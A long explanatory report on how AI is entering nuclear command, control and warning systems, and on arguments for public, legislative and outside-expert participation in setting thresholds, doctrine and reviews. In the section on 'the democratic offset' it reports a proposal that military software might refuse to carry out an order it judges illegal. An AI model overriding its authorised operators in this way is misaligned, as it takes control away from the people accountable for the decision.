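# Public participation in governing AI in nuclear command, control and weapons decisions

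## How AI enters nuclear decisions and who decides about it now

States with nuclear weapons are adding artificial intelligence (AI) to the systems that warn them of attack, sort intelligence and prepare options for their leaders. Governments, armed forces and their contractors make nearly all the decisions about this, mostly in secret. Public participation here means any organised way for people outside the executive and the armed forces to learn about these decisions, advise on them, scrutinise them or make them. Political theorists, nuclear specialists, disarmament campaigners and defence officials disagree about how much of it there should be, partly because they have different decisions in mind. Firing a missile, writing a doctrine, buying software and negotiating with a rival are separate decisions, and different people control them.

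### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and send orders to its nuclear forces. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, cite an estimate that American NC3 includes more than 200 ground, space and airborne systems, and most NC3 systems also serve conventional forces. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, writes that NC3 must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise.

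Early warning is the part of NC3 that detects and assesses possible missile launches. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rising missile, and ground radars track it later in its flight. US practice requires reports from more than one independent kind of sensor, so that a fault in one is not mistaken for an attack. Staff at command centres combine the reports, judge whether the threat is real and call senior officers and officials into a conference.

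From that point the leader relies on decision support, meaning software that gathers, ranks or summarises information and options for the person deciding. The US president can choose a prepared strike plan or an option that planners at US Strategic Command, the headquarters for nuclear forces, have adapted to the crisis. The president confirms his identity with a code, and the Pentagon's command centre turns the choice into a short encrypted message. Two people must independently confirm such an order before acting on it, and electronic locks prevent most of the weapons from being armed without an authentic command.

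### The AI on record and the AI that analysts infer

Some NC3 systems have contained AI for decades. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) traces this use to the Cold War, when the AI consisted of programs that followed explicit rules written by people. Such programs work well where inputs and outcomes are predictable. The current debate is about machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data, and especially deep learning, whose inner workings are hard even for its developers to interpret. A statement that NC3 "already uses AI" may therefore be true of rule-based programs without implying that NC3 uses machine learning.

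Early warning is the best-documented use of machine learning in this field. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes two American projects. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile, in order to reduce false tracks. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, has since announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Human operators still interpret the warnings. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, add another use, defending NC3 networks against cyberattack. They also judge that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office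 work.

Officials intend to go further than these projects. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and spoke of adopting it in the nuclear systems architecture. According to Hays, the US military has designed its next generation of protected communications satellites, due by the 2030s, so that it can add machine learning later.

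The rest is inference, some of it sound. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to be used mainly in warning and decision support. They also see a role for it in targeting, where it would update and re-rank target lists as intelligence comes in, and in communications, where it would route orders through jammed or damaged networks. They consider it "highly likely" that integration is already under way. They base this partly on OpenAI's supply of models to three US nuclear weapons laboratories and Anthropic's evaluation of one of its own models with the agency that oversees those laboratories. But the laboratories do scientific work on weapons and materials, so a model that helps a physicist at Los Alamos is weak evidence that one is being used in the warning chain.

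Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, takes nearly the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). He finds no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into NC3 systems or its formal decision-making procedures. This claim is more convincing for launch orders than for sensors. It is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony or the Northrop Grumman project, since missile warning is one of the functions the Pentagon assigns to NC3.

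Shanahan is more worried by the indirect route, which he thinks is almost certain. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports on a rival's submarines, and the summary could then feed into a wider assessment that reaches a nuclear planner who doesn't know that a machine wrote part of it. He wants US leaders to require disclosure of any generative AI used in preparing assessments that support nuclear options. Isabelle Williams makes a similar point in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), which lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support as areas where AI is already entering the nuclear enterprise. Her examples of such uses in practice come from the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran, so extending them to nuclear operations is again an inference, though a small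 one when the same sensors and networks serve both.

Nearly all of this concerns the United States. In 2023 Saltini found that official sources gave few details of how any of the five nuclear states in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) planned to use advanced AI in these systems, and that there was especially little public information about China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom. China has a simpler and newer NC3 system than the United States, which would let it install modern software faster, but that doesn't mean it has done so.

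### Half an hour of warning

According to Hays, the warning time for an intercontinental attack can be as little as 15 to 30 minutes. The US government publishes no timetable for what happens in that time, so the minutes given here are only a plausible way to divide a thirty-minute flight. The order of events follows Hays.

- Minutes 0 to 2: missiles leave their silos. Infrared satellites register the heat, and software separates it from decoys and natural phenomena before an operator sees a possible launch.
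- Minutes 2 to 8: officers check the sensors and ask whether the report makes sense. A first conference assesses the warning. Most alarms should end here.
- Minutes 8 to 12: radars pick up the incoming objects, or fail to. If the signs hold, a missile attack conference brings in the president, the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and Strategic Command.
- Minutes 12 to 20: the president hears an assessment, a list of options and advice, and decides whether to fire, wait or do nothing.
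- Minutes 20 to 25: if the president orders a strike, the message goes out, crews verify it, and land-based missiles can leave. Nobody can recall them.
- Minute 30: the first warheads land.

For a missile from a submarine near the coast, the whole list shrinks to a few minutes.

Launch on warning means firing after warning systems report an incoming attack but before it hits. A state that can absorb an attack and still retaliate does not need to do this. The United States deliberately does not say whether it would launch on warning, after the first detonations, or only once the attack was over. The theory is that an enemy who does not know will not risk a surprise strike. This ambiguity also makes it hard for outsiders to know how much depends on the warning being right.

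By minute 12 the president is relying almost entirely on decisions other people made years earlier. One of those decisions set the alarm threshold, the signal strength at which a system reports an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 100,000 on any day, and that a warning system never misses one but reports a false attack on 1 day in 10,000. False alarms then outnumber real ones ten to one, so an alarm is real only about 9% of the time. If a second sensor has the same error rate and entirely separate faults, both will report a false attack together on only 1 day in 100 million, and an alarm from both will be real 99.9% of the time.

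That arithmetic is the reason for requiring independent sensors, and it no longer holds if the two share a fault. Software that merges satellite and radar data into a single result could introduce such a fault, so Hays asks that it preserve the separate indications. He also asks how much weight officers should give to newer, cheaper satellites that have not passed the strict certification required of older ones. Someone will have to set a threshold. A lower one catches fainter signals but raises more false alarms, so choosing it means weighing the risk of a missed attack against the risk of a mistaken war, which is a value judgment as well as an engineering one.

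Another such choice is what the screen shows, which may be a confidence score, the raw tracks or a warning that two sensors disagree. Designers have to account for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence. Psychologists first described it in studies of pilots and cockpit aids, so its strength in a nuclear command post is an extrapolation, but Shanahan expects time pressure, ambiguity and stress to make it worse. The list of options is also a choice. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an editorial by its director Daryl Kimball, warns that commanders under pressure could receive menus of responses from an algorithm that leave out less conventional courses a person might have thought of. A president would have perhaps eight minutes to think of a missing option, such as waiting for radar confirmation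 or calling the other leader.

There is disagreement about whether AI would lengthen or shorten those minutes. Hays thinks well-designed systems could make a warning clearer sooner, leaving time for longer conferences among more people. Kimball expects AI-enabled warfare to reduce the time for judgment, and Williams adds that people may have to rely on AI to keep up. The same software could lead to either outcome, depending on whether a government's doctrine calls for using the time saved to deliberate or to respond faster.

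Proposals for public participation concern the thresholds, screens, menus and doctrines, which officials have months or years to settle. No serious proposal would involve the public in the launch decision itself, because a citizens' panel cannot meet in a quarter of an hour. The closest measure is the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, a bill that members of the US Congress have introduced repeatedly since 2016. It would require Congress to declare war before a president could use nuclear weapons first, but it would not restrict retaliation.

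### Who decides what

It helps to separate four kinds of decision.

| Decision | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to launch | The president alone | The prime minister alone; sealed letters instruct submarine captains in case they lose all contact |
| Doctrine and alert level | The president and the Defense Department, who publish part of it in nuclear posture reviews; the Joint Chiefs coordinate changes of alert | The prime minister and senior ministers, who publish part of it in defence reviews |
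| Design, purchase and testing of systems | Strategic Command leads, several services and agencies buy, Congress funds | The Ministry of Defence buys, Parliament votes the money |
| Rules between states | The president; treaties need the Senate's consent, political statements do not | Ministers; Parliament can object to a treaty before ratification, but has no such power over political statements |

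In each country the launch decision has one clear owner, but many organisations share the design decisions, which is where AI enters first. Hays complains that, although Strategic Command formally leads on NC3, too many responsibilities remain divided among other organisations, and the rules by which the Pentagon certifies a system as fit for nuclear use are secret. A programme office, contractor or testing team unknown to the public may therefore decide what an officer sees at minute three.

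In Britain's best-known vote on nuclear weapons, in 2016, MPs voted on whether to build new submarines, but not on the software that would inform a prime minister. Britain's warning radar, at Fylingdales in Yorkshire, is part of the American network, so British ministers probably inherit some US design choices.

In other countries, too, very few people make the launch decision. Russia, like the United States, has a vast Cold War system under a single decision-maker, and in France the president decides. Saltini and colleagues describe more collective arrangements in South Asia. India has a Political Council under the prime minister, supported by an Executive Council. Pakistan has a National Command Authority, also under the prime minister, whose Strategic Plans Division has working authority over nuclear matters.

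### What nuclear states have declared about human control

Human control, often called "human in the loop", is the requirement that people, not machines, decide on nuclear use. All five NPT nuclear states endorse the idea, though Saltini found it unclear how far their interpretations overlap. They differ mostly in how much of the decision chain the commitment covers.

The oldest and broadest wording comes from a 2022 working paper in which France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" seems to cover early warning and decision support. But Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI, and that the US State Department dropped the same language from the final version of its declaration on military AI. Britain's defence AI strategy, also from 2022, does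 mention AI, promising human political control of nuclear weapons however the country uses AI in its strategic systems.

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such joint statement by the United States and China. Scharre and Depp consider it a valuable first step. The statement is not binding on either side. It is also narrower than the 2022 text, because a government could comply with it even if a machine wrote the whole assessment on which the president acted. Cotton returned to the broader wording in 2025, Congress has included its own policy statement in a defence act, and the UN General Assembly has addressed the subject in resolution 80/23.

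Washington and Beijing reached two newer agreements in the autumn of 2026. In September Xi and President Donald Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. According to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes and that no major military operation should start without a human. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, though a nuclear strike would surely count as a major operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed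 to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted a week later that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

At the same summit Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin signed a joint text, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) reproduces in full. They repeat that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The text does not mention AI. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, called it symbolic because it contains no arms-control commitments and no date for the dialogue to begin.

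More states have endorsed the principle, but it still has little detail. Kimball, for the Arms Control Association, calls it necessary but insufficient because states have not agreed on definitions, rules of conduct or ways to hold one another to account. The leaders made these statements without putting them to a legislature, and none of the statements gives people outside government a way to check whether a state is keeping its word.

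### Degrees of participation, and for whom

Public participation ranges from being informed to making the decision. At the least, a government informs people, for instance by publishing which parts of NC3 use machine learning and which never will. It may also consult them, while remaining free to ignore their views. People advise when they have an established role in the process and officials must at least consider their recommendations. They oversee when they can see records, question officials and report on failures, which in this field usually requires a security clearance or a legislature with access to secrets. They decide when their choice binds the government, as in a referendum or a vote of parliament. A demand for "public involvement" in nuclear AI could mean any of these, and objections to letting the public decide often don't apply to informing it.

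It also matters whether the participants are citizens, outside experts or civil society groups. Citizens have a claim to take part because their lives would depend on the result, though most have no special knowledge. One way to involve them is a citizens' assembly, a group that organisers choose by lot to mirror the population and that hears evidence before making recommendations. Outside experts are specialists who do not work for the government making the decision, whether or not they hold a security clearance. They may know more about machine learning than the officials do. Civil society means organised groups outside government and business, such as campaigns, professional bodies, churches and research institutes. These categories overlap. Kimball, who runs an advocacy organisation and has spent a career on arms control, is both an outside expert and part of civil society.

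Proposals from within the nuclear field mostly involve experts. Shanahan wants military and intelligence leaders to study AI's influence across all the systems that touch nuclear decisions, with help from technology companies and universities. Such a study would be a form of advice. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to hold fail-safe reviews, which are systematic, independent examinations of how its forces and NC3 could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. These reviews would be advice or oversight, depending on the reviewers' powers.

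Under OpenAI's agreement with the weapons laboratories, OpenAI researchers with security clearances review how the laboratories use the company's models and consult on safety. They have this role because OpenAI supplies the models. Citizens, by contrast, can learn from Strategic Command's public testimony that the command will use AI and that a human will stay in the loop.

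## The case for giving citizens a say

Some political theorists think it is wrong that citizens have no part in making these plans, even if the plans are good. Their argument, updated for AI, runs roughly as follows.

1. People who bear a grave risk from a decision should have a share in making it.
2. Nuclear war puts everyone at risk, and decisions about doctrine, alert levels and warning systems make it more or less likely.
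3. Present arrangements give the public almost no share in those decisions.
4. AI makes this worse, because it turns value judgments that commanders used to make into settings that engineers choose.
5. Citizens should therefore have a larger share in nuclear decisions than they have now, including decisions about AI.

The argument supports giving citizens a larger say in governing AI in nuclear weapons decisions, but not the final word. Anything from publishing more information to holding a citizens' assembly could provide some of that say.

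Few people dispute the second premise. The third dates back to at least 1953, when the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that democratic processes "do not operate effectively" on atomic energy policy (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016). It is somewhat overstated. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (van Buuren, 2025) points out that legislatures approve the budgets for nuclear arsenals and that American public opinion constrained presidents during the Cold War. The premise is closest to the truth for launch decisions and for the technical choices inside NC3. Secrecy also makes even past decisions hard to judge, since US nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to become public.

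The first premise is too strong. Airline passengers bear the risk of a badly designed wing, but few people think they should vote on its design. Anyone who makes the argument has to explain why nuclear weapons are different.

### Dahl, Scarry and Benedict

Dahl gave the fullest explanation in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985). "Guardianship" is his name for rule by a qualified few on the ground that ordinary citizens lack the knowledge to decide. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture he gave in Chile and adapted from the book, Dahl (1985) lists five questions that any nuclear policy has to answer: whether nuclear war can ever be justified, whether a state may threaten it in order to prevent it, whether and when a state may use the weapons, which targets it may attack, and at what point surrender would be better than fighting on. Passengers and aircraft engineers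 share the goal of a safe plane, but people who agree on every fact about nuclear weapons can still answer Dahl's questions differently. He sees no reason to think that the few people who make nuclear policy have special moral skill, and suspects that their training may even dull it.

He also doubts experts' practical judgment. In the 1970s the United States put several independently aimed warheads on each missile. Critics with no inside knowledge predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same. After it did, the Pentagon proposed going back to single warheads. As late as 1982 the North American warning centre had no reliable emergency power supply. These cases show that experts make mistakes, though not that citizens would make fewer.

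Dahl is more persuasive on risk. He imagines a choice between two strategies. One offers a substantial chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if war came, it would kill nearly everyone in the United States. The other is much less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill perhaps a quarter of the population. Dahl says there is no expert answer, because the choice depends on how much worse one thinks the greater catastrophe would be and how much risk one will accept to avoid it.

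Dahl supports the point with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two responses to an epidemic that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 for certain, while the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most chose the first. When the psychologists reworded the options but kept the odds and outcomes the same, most chose the second, and sophisticated respondents switched as readily as naive ones. Dahl takes this as evidence that experts lose their advantage in judging risk. But ordinary people switched too, so anyone who consults the public about nuclear risk would have to consider how the wording affects the answers.

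Dahl does not object to delegation itself. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear weapons are not only a threat to our survival but democracy* quotes a passage from the book in which he distinguishes delegating authority from "alienating" it. Citizens delegate authority when they understand a matter well enough to set the terms on which someone else decides. If they understand less than that, they alienate it, losing control to a regime of guardians that still looks like a democracy.

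Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor of aesthetics, goes much further in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). According to Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014), she calls nuclear weapons "out of ratio" because they let a very small number of people kill a very large number. She reads the US Constitution as placing two checks on war. Congress had to declare it, and enough citizens had to be willing to fight it. She thinks the second check had real force, and attributes the South's defeat in the American Civil War partly to the desertion of 250,000 soldiers. Nuclear missiles can be launched without that consent. In *An Interview with Elaine Scarry* (Ablow, 2019), she says that the "architecture" of the weapons removes both Congress and the population from the decision, and that over seven decades people have come to accept that the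 country does not need them for its defence.

Reviewers found her constitutional law weaker than her political theory. Kirkus Reviews complained that she never explains how Congress's authorisations of force since 1941 differ in substance from declarations of war. *Bomb Control*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, questions whether the Constitution requires all citizens to share in the use of force. But her point about the second brake doesn't depend on the Constitution. Van Buuren makes the same point about any democracy, arguing that people can dodge a draft or disrupt a long war but cannot withdraw consent from a war that is over in an hour.

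Kennette Benedict, a former head of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, draws on both writers but focuses mainly on procedure. In an essay for the president taking office in 2017, published by the disarmament foundation Ploughshares, she proposed four steps. The United States would take its weapons off high alert, if necessary by removing warheads from missiles, so that a president had time to consult. It would publish more about its arsenal and war plans, including potential targets and the likely effects of striking them. Legislators, outside experts and other interested groups would join the nuclear posture review, and Congress would have to declare war before any first use. In a later essay, Benedict added that candidates should debate nuclear weapons at every election, schools should teach about them, and former officials should speak out. She recalls that when she asked questions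 early in her career, people with security clearances told her, "if only you knew, you would understand, but I can't tell you."

Dahl, Benedict and Scarry would probably give different advice about AI, which none of these works discusses. Dahl's argument applies readily to warning software, because a value judgment built into a program is still a value judgment. Benedict could add AI to the posture review. Scarry would probably reject a citizens' panel on early warning, because it might strengthen the belief that government oversight makes it legitimate to possess nuclear weapons. She thinks that belief is the greatest danger. She wants the nuclear states to use their own constitutions to get rid of the weapons and, in the meantime, wants presidents to report each year how often they have considered a nuclear option. She counts nine occasions when presidents from Eisenhower to Nixon did so,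 eight of them unknown to the public at the time.

Benedict also expects that a public which fully understood nuclear war would greatly reduce the role of nuclear weapons. Her prediction may be right, but the democratic argument doesn't depend on it. Under the five numbered steps, an informed public that preferred a larger arsenal would still be entitled to be heard.

Van Buuren offers a way to decide between Scarry and the reformers by separating the obstacles to democratic control that come from strategy from those that come from the weapons themselves. Concentrating power in one person makes sense only if a state must be able to retaliate within minutes. India, by contrast, plans to retaliate after its leadership has regrouped. First use is rarely that urgent either. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide on a first strike if the Soviet Union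 attacked Europe. Speed is also no reason to exclude the public from decisions about software design. The obstacles that come from the weapons are permanent, because nobody can reverse a nuclear war and it would probably destroy the institutions that could hold a leader to account. So van Buuren agrees with Scarry that nuclear weapons can never be fully compatible with democracy, but thinks governments could still make nuclear policy much more democratic.

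### A value judgment inside a setting

The fourth premise is new but easy to overstate, because warning systems had thresholds long before machine learning, and engineers helped to choose them. Machine learning moves more of the judgment into the software. An officer who used to compare a faint radar track with a satellite report before deciding whether to wake a general may instead receive one score that a program has computed from both. Whoever tuned the program has already decided how much evidence is enough, and a commander may have approved the setting without realising that it involved a moral choice.

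Governments do not publish the settings of their warning systems, so all the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack in a given year is 1 in 1,000, and engineers can tune a warning system in two ways.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 99% | 90% |
| False alarms | One a year | One in ten years |
| Chance that an alarm is real | About 0.1% | About 0.9% |
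| Chance of a missed attack in any year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

As before, attacks are so rare that false alarms far outnumber real ones. Setting A raises an average of 0.00099 real alarms and one false alarm a year, while Setting B raises 0.0009 real alarms and 0.1 false ones. An alarm under B is about nine times as likely to be real, but B is also ten times as likely to miss an attack.

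Moving from B to A adds 0.9 false alarms a year and detects 0.00009 more attacks a year, or 10,000 extra false alarms for each extra attack detected. Whether A is better depends on how often a false alarm would lead to a mistaken launch, and on how bad a mistaken war is compared with a missed attack. If one false alarm in 10,000 led to a launch, A would be better only for someone who thought missing an attack was worse than starting a war by mistake. If one in a million did, A would be better unless a mistaken war was more than 100 times as bad as a missed attack.

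Nobody can measure the first quantity with any confidence, because no false alarm has yet led to a launch. The second is impossible to measure. A better sensor might reduce both kinds of error, but engineers would still have to choose its setting. No technical fact shows whether A or B is better.

The answer also depends on doctrine. A country that is prepared to retaliate later gives up less by choosing B than a country that relies on launch on warning. A programme office that picks A may therefore be partly settling a question of doctrine that its government has deliberately left open.

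This shows that engineers and commanders have no special authority over one of the values that go into the threshold, but not that citizens should set the threshold themselves. An elected minister could supply that value, or a group of citizens could say which error they fear more and leave engineers to turn their answer into the threshold.

### The democratic offset

Thumfart (2023), in *The democratic offset*, argues that building debate and participation into military AI can give democracies an advantage over rivals that decide in secret. He starts from research suggesting that authoritarian states gain an advantage in some kinds of AI because they can collect their citizens' data without restriction, and that AI in turn helps them control those citizens. He offers his proposal as an alternative to the Pentagon's "Third Offset Strategy" of 2014 to 2018, which tried to make up for the rise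 of China and Russia with better technology.

Thumfart attributes the advantage to what he calls cognitive diversity. People with different training and experience notice different threats and question different assumptions, so a system they have helped shape should cope better with surprises. He borrows a practical method from the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, which would require developers to find at least one other way to represent the same event in data, consult the people the system affects, and keep records that auditors can follow. In a warning system, a second model built on different assumptions would be useful for the same reason as a second sensor, provided the two models did not share the same faults.

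Thumfart also wants soldiers and machines to be able to contest each other's decisions. Software might warn an operator that an order looks illegal, or even refuse to carry it out. Such a refusal would be hard to reconcile with the requirement that nuclear weapons always work when the president orders their use. A famous example of a human contesting a machine is the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 rejected a false satellite warning of an American nuclear missile attack.

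The Petrov case supports leaving people free to disbelieve a machine, but it fits poorly with Thumfart's larger claim that people learn to disobey by living in a democracy, because Petrov served in the armed forces of a dictatorship. Thumfart's other evidence is also indirect, including management research on diverse teams and the success of Ukrainian volunteers with civilian drones and online intelligence. He also cites a remark by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that limits on free speech would have prevented China from producing something like ChatGPT, but Chinese companies have since produced similar systems. Thumfart himself calls the idea philosophical speculation and asks researchers to test it.

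Petrov is Thumfart's only nuclear case, and the rest concern military AI in general. The proposal to make developers defend their model against a rival one seems sound for NC3. It gives less support to public participation, because Thumfart accepts that much of the deliberation could not take place in public for security reasons. A varied group of people with security clearances might provide most of the benefit. If so, citizens' claim to take part has to rest on fairness, and a government that honoured it might have to accept some drawbacks.

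### Whether elections are enough

A defender of present arrangements could say that voters in a democracy already have enough say because they choose the people who control nuclear weapons. Benedict replies that individual leaders can fall ill, take bribes or judge badly, which is why the Constitution gives the decision for war to the largest deliberative body in the government. This is a good reason to involve Congress, but a weaker one for involving other citizens.

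Van Buuren's reply raises a more basic problem about what a vote can express. On the usual view, deterrence works only if an enemy believes the leader would fire, so a candidate who would never fire has to sound exactly like one who would. Voters who want the threat but not the war cannot tell which candidate they are getting, so their votes cannot count as consent to using the weapons. If the mere existence of an arsenal deters, as some people believe, candidates could say frankly whether they would fire. But the public would then have to trust both that the threat works and that nobody will ever carry it out.

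This reasoning doesn't carry over neatly to AI. A candidate need not bluff about how a warning system weighs a missed attack against a false alarm, because voters don't know the setting exists. Dahl's distinction between delegating and alienating is more useful here. Democracies hand many technical decisions to officials, such as whether a new drug is safe enough to sell. Van Buuren accepts this as democratic so long as the public can hold the officials to account. A drug regulator publishes its reasons, and a legislature can change its powers. But when a programme office sets a secret threshold under secret certification rules, voters cannot judge that choice at the next election.

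Elections authorise leaders to make nuclear decisions, but leaders learn almost nothing from them about which errors the public would rather risk. The objection still has some force, because a legislature that asked harder questions in closed session might fix much of the problem without giving ordinary citizens a new role. Benedict's own list of reforms begins with Congress.

### People at risk who have no vote

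The first premise, that everyone who bears a risk should share in the decision, has the awkward consequence that foreigners who bear the risk should share in it too. Political theorists call this the all-affected principle, under which a decision should be open to everyone it affects. Some prefer the narrower all-subjected principle, which includes only those whom a state coerces. The two often give different answers. For example, a new tax in one country may harm its neighbours' exports without coercing anyone there, so only the all-affected principle would give those neighbours a say.

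In *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, van Buuren argues that they give the same answer for nuclear weapons. A nuclear war would affect everyone, notably through damage to the climate and the famines that followed. Deterrence also coerces people even if no one fires, because it threatens whole populations to limit what their governments do. Van Buuren calculates that even if every American and every Russian could vote on a nuclear war, only about 6% of humanity would have had a say.

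A critic of the whole argument can say that no one can hold a world vote on alarm thresholds, so either the premise requires the impossible or its supporters don't really believe it. Van Buuren accepts that no nuclear state can satisfy the principle, but answers that partial improvements are still worth having. That answer seems right, if limited, because most principles of fairness are impossible to satisfy completely and people still use them to compare arrangements.

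But giving one country's citizens more say does not necessarily bring a decision closer to what everyone affected would choose. Suppose a panel of Americans had to choose between Settings A and B. The victims of a missed attack would mostly be their neighbours, and the first victims of a mistaken launch would be foreigners. The panel might well prefer A, while a panel drawn from the whole world preferred B. Fear of retaliation would correct some of this bias, since a mistaken launch at Russia would soon kill Americans too, but it would give less protection to people in countries that cannot retaliate.

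As a partial remedy, Benedict proposes that American citizens work with their counterparts abroad, especially in other nuclear states. Allies can ask to be consulted, but even they have little control. In the 1980s the United States secretly replaced nuclear weapons on Dutch soil, despite the largest protests in Dutch history. Publication reaches more people than cooperation between citizens or consultation with allies. If a government disclosed how its warning systems balance the risk of missed attacks against the risk of false alarms, people in every country could read it and object, whether or not they had a vote.

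## The case for review by experts outside government

Even if governments published the settings of their warning systems, most readers could not tell whether the software worked. Many nuclear specialists who want outsiders involved start from this problem rather than from democratic rights, so their case applies equally to dictatorships and democracies. They argue that nuclear staffs know too little about modern AI, that AI developers know too little about nuclear operations, and that outsiders would find faults that insiders miss.

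### What each side does not know

Isabelle Williams, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), argues for review by experts outside government. She writes that the people who build the most advanced AI models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators and policymakers do not understand advanced AI. She lists three assumptions that may have guided earlier safety reviews and may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment stays central to decisions, and that engineers can adequately test a technology.

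Nobody has a recording of a large nuclear attack, so developers have to test early-warning models partly on simulated ones. A model can score well on the simulated attacks and still fail on a real one, in ways that a machine-learning specialist would look for and a missile officer might not. The officer might notice that no real enemy would attack in the way the simulation assumed.

Closed organisations also tend to test their systems against their own assumptions. Peter Hayes, director of the Nautilus Institute, a research group, gives an example that does not involve AI. Nautilus used freedom of information law to obtain a 2020 Strategic Command instruction on how the armed services test nuclear weapons and estimate their reliability. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, Hayes (2026) writes that the instruction also treats NC3 as a system that testers can measure. He argues that these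 methods may give commanders false confidence that strikes would go as planned and that they could still control nuclear operations while under nuclear attack. Hayes is one critic, and Strategic Command may have answers it cannot publish. But when an organisation chooses the conditions of its own test, a good result shows only that the system works under those conditions.

Shanahan doubts that anyone can test the whole of NC3. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many ordinary military systems feed into them. He writes that no current model or simulation can capture all this in a real crisis. Outside experts could not test all of it either, but they might make different mistakes from the insiders.

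Reviewers who think differently from a system's engineers can be more useful than more skilled reviewers who think like them. Suppose a system has 100 faults and its engineers find 80. An outside team that finds only half of all faults, but whose blind spots are unrelated to the engineers', will find about 10 of the remaining 20. A more skilled team that trained in the same places as the engineers might find only the same 80.

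The case for outside review does not depend on a right to take part. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), its co-chairs, former energy secretary Ernest Moniz and former senator Sam Nunn, based their call for reviews on every nuclear state's "vital national interest" in preventing a mistake. Some who hold this position leave no place for ordinary citizens. NTI's fact sheet *The Fail-Safe Review* asks for input from the private sector, scientists and government experts. That fits the aim of finding faults, but it limits what the argument can settle, because experts can estimate a warning system's error rates but have no special expertise in judging which error is worse.

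### Four proposals

Four proposals would bring in more knowledge, though one of them concerns nuclear power and another relies entirely on government bodies.

| Proposal | Who takes part | What they see | What they produce | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe review | Reviewers from outside the nuclear forces | Secret systems and documents | A largely secret report | The defense secretary and Congress hear the results, but neither has to adopt them |
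| AI risk assessment framework | Six government bodies | Secret systems, with operators using them | A standard set of tests | The Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Defense and Energy Departments, would weigh the results |
| Think-tank working groups | Academics, technologists, company staff, former and serving officials | Apparently no secret material | Policy recommendations | Nobody |
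| Observatory for nuclear energy | AI and nuclear experts, members of the public | Survey answers, and perhaps confidential material through a review board | A public website and proposed norms | Nobody |

### Fail-safe reviews

The idea of a nuclear fail-safe dates back to at least 1958. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer 2025), a brief for the European Leadership Network, a group of past and present European leaders, quotes a memorandum from that year on American bombers, which would take off on alert but would not continue to their targets without a specific instruction. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* lists modern safeguards, including coded locks, physical arming switches and the rule that no one person can launch a weapon. A fail-safe review examines whether such safeguards still work and what else a state needs.

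Only the United States is known to have held comprehensive reviews of this kind. The first ran from 1990 to 1992. Dick Cheney, then defense secretary, chartered it with Nunn's strong support, and Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, chaired it. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), the reviewers protected their independence by hearing experts from outside government, taking account of dissent, and using red teams, which attack a plan or system to expose its weaknesses.

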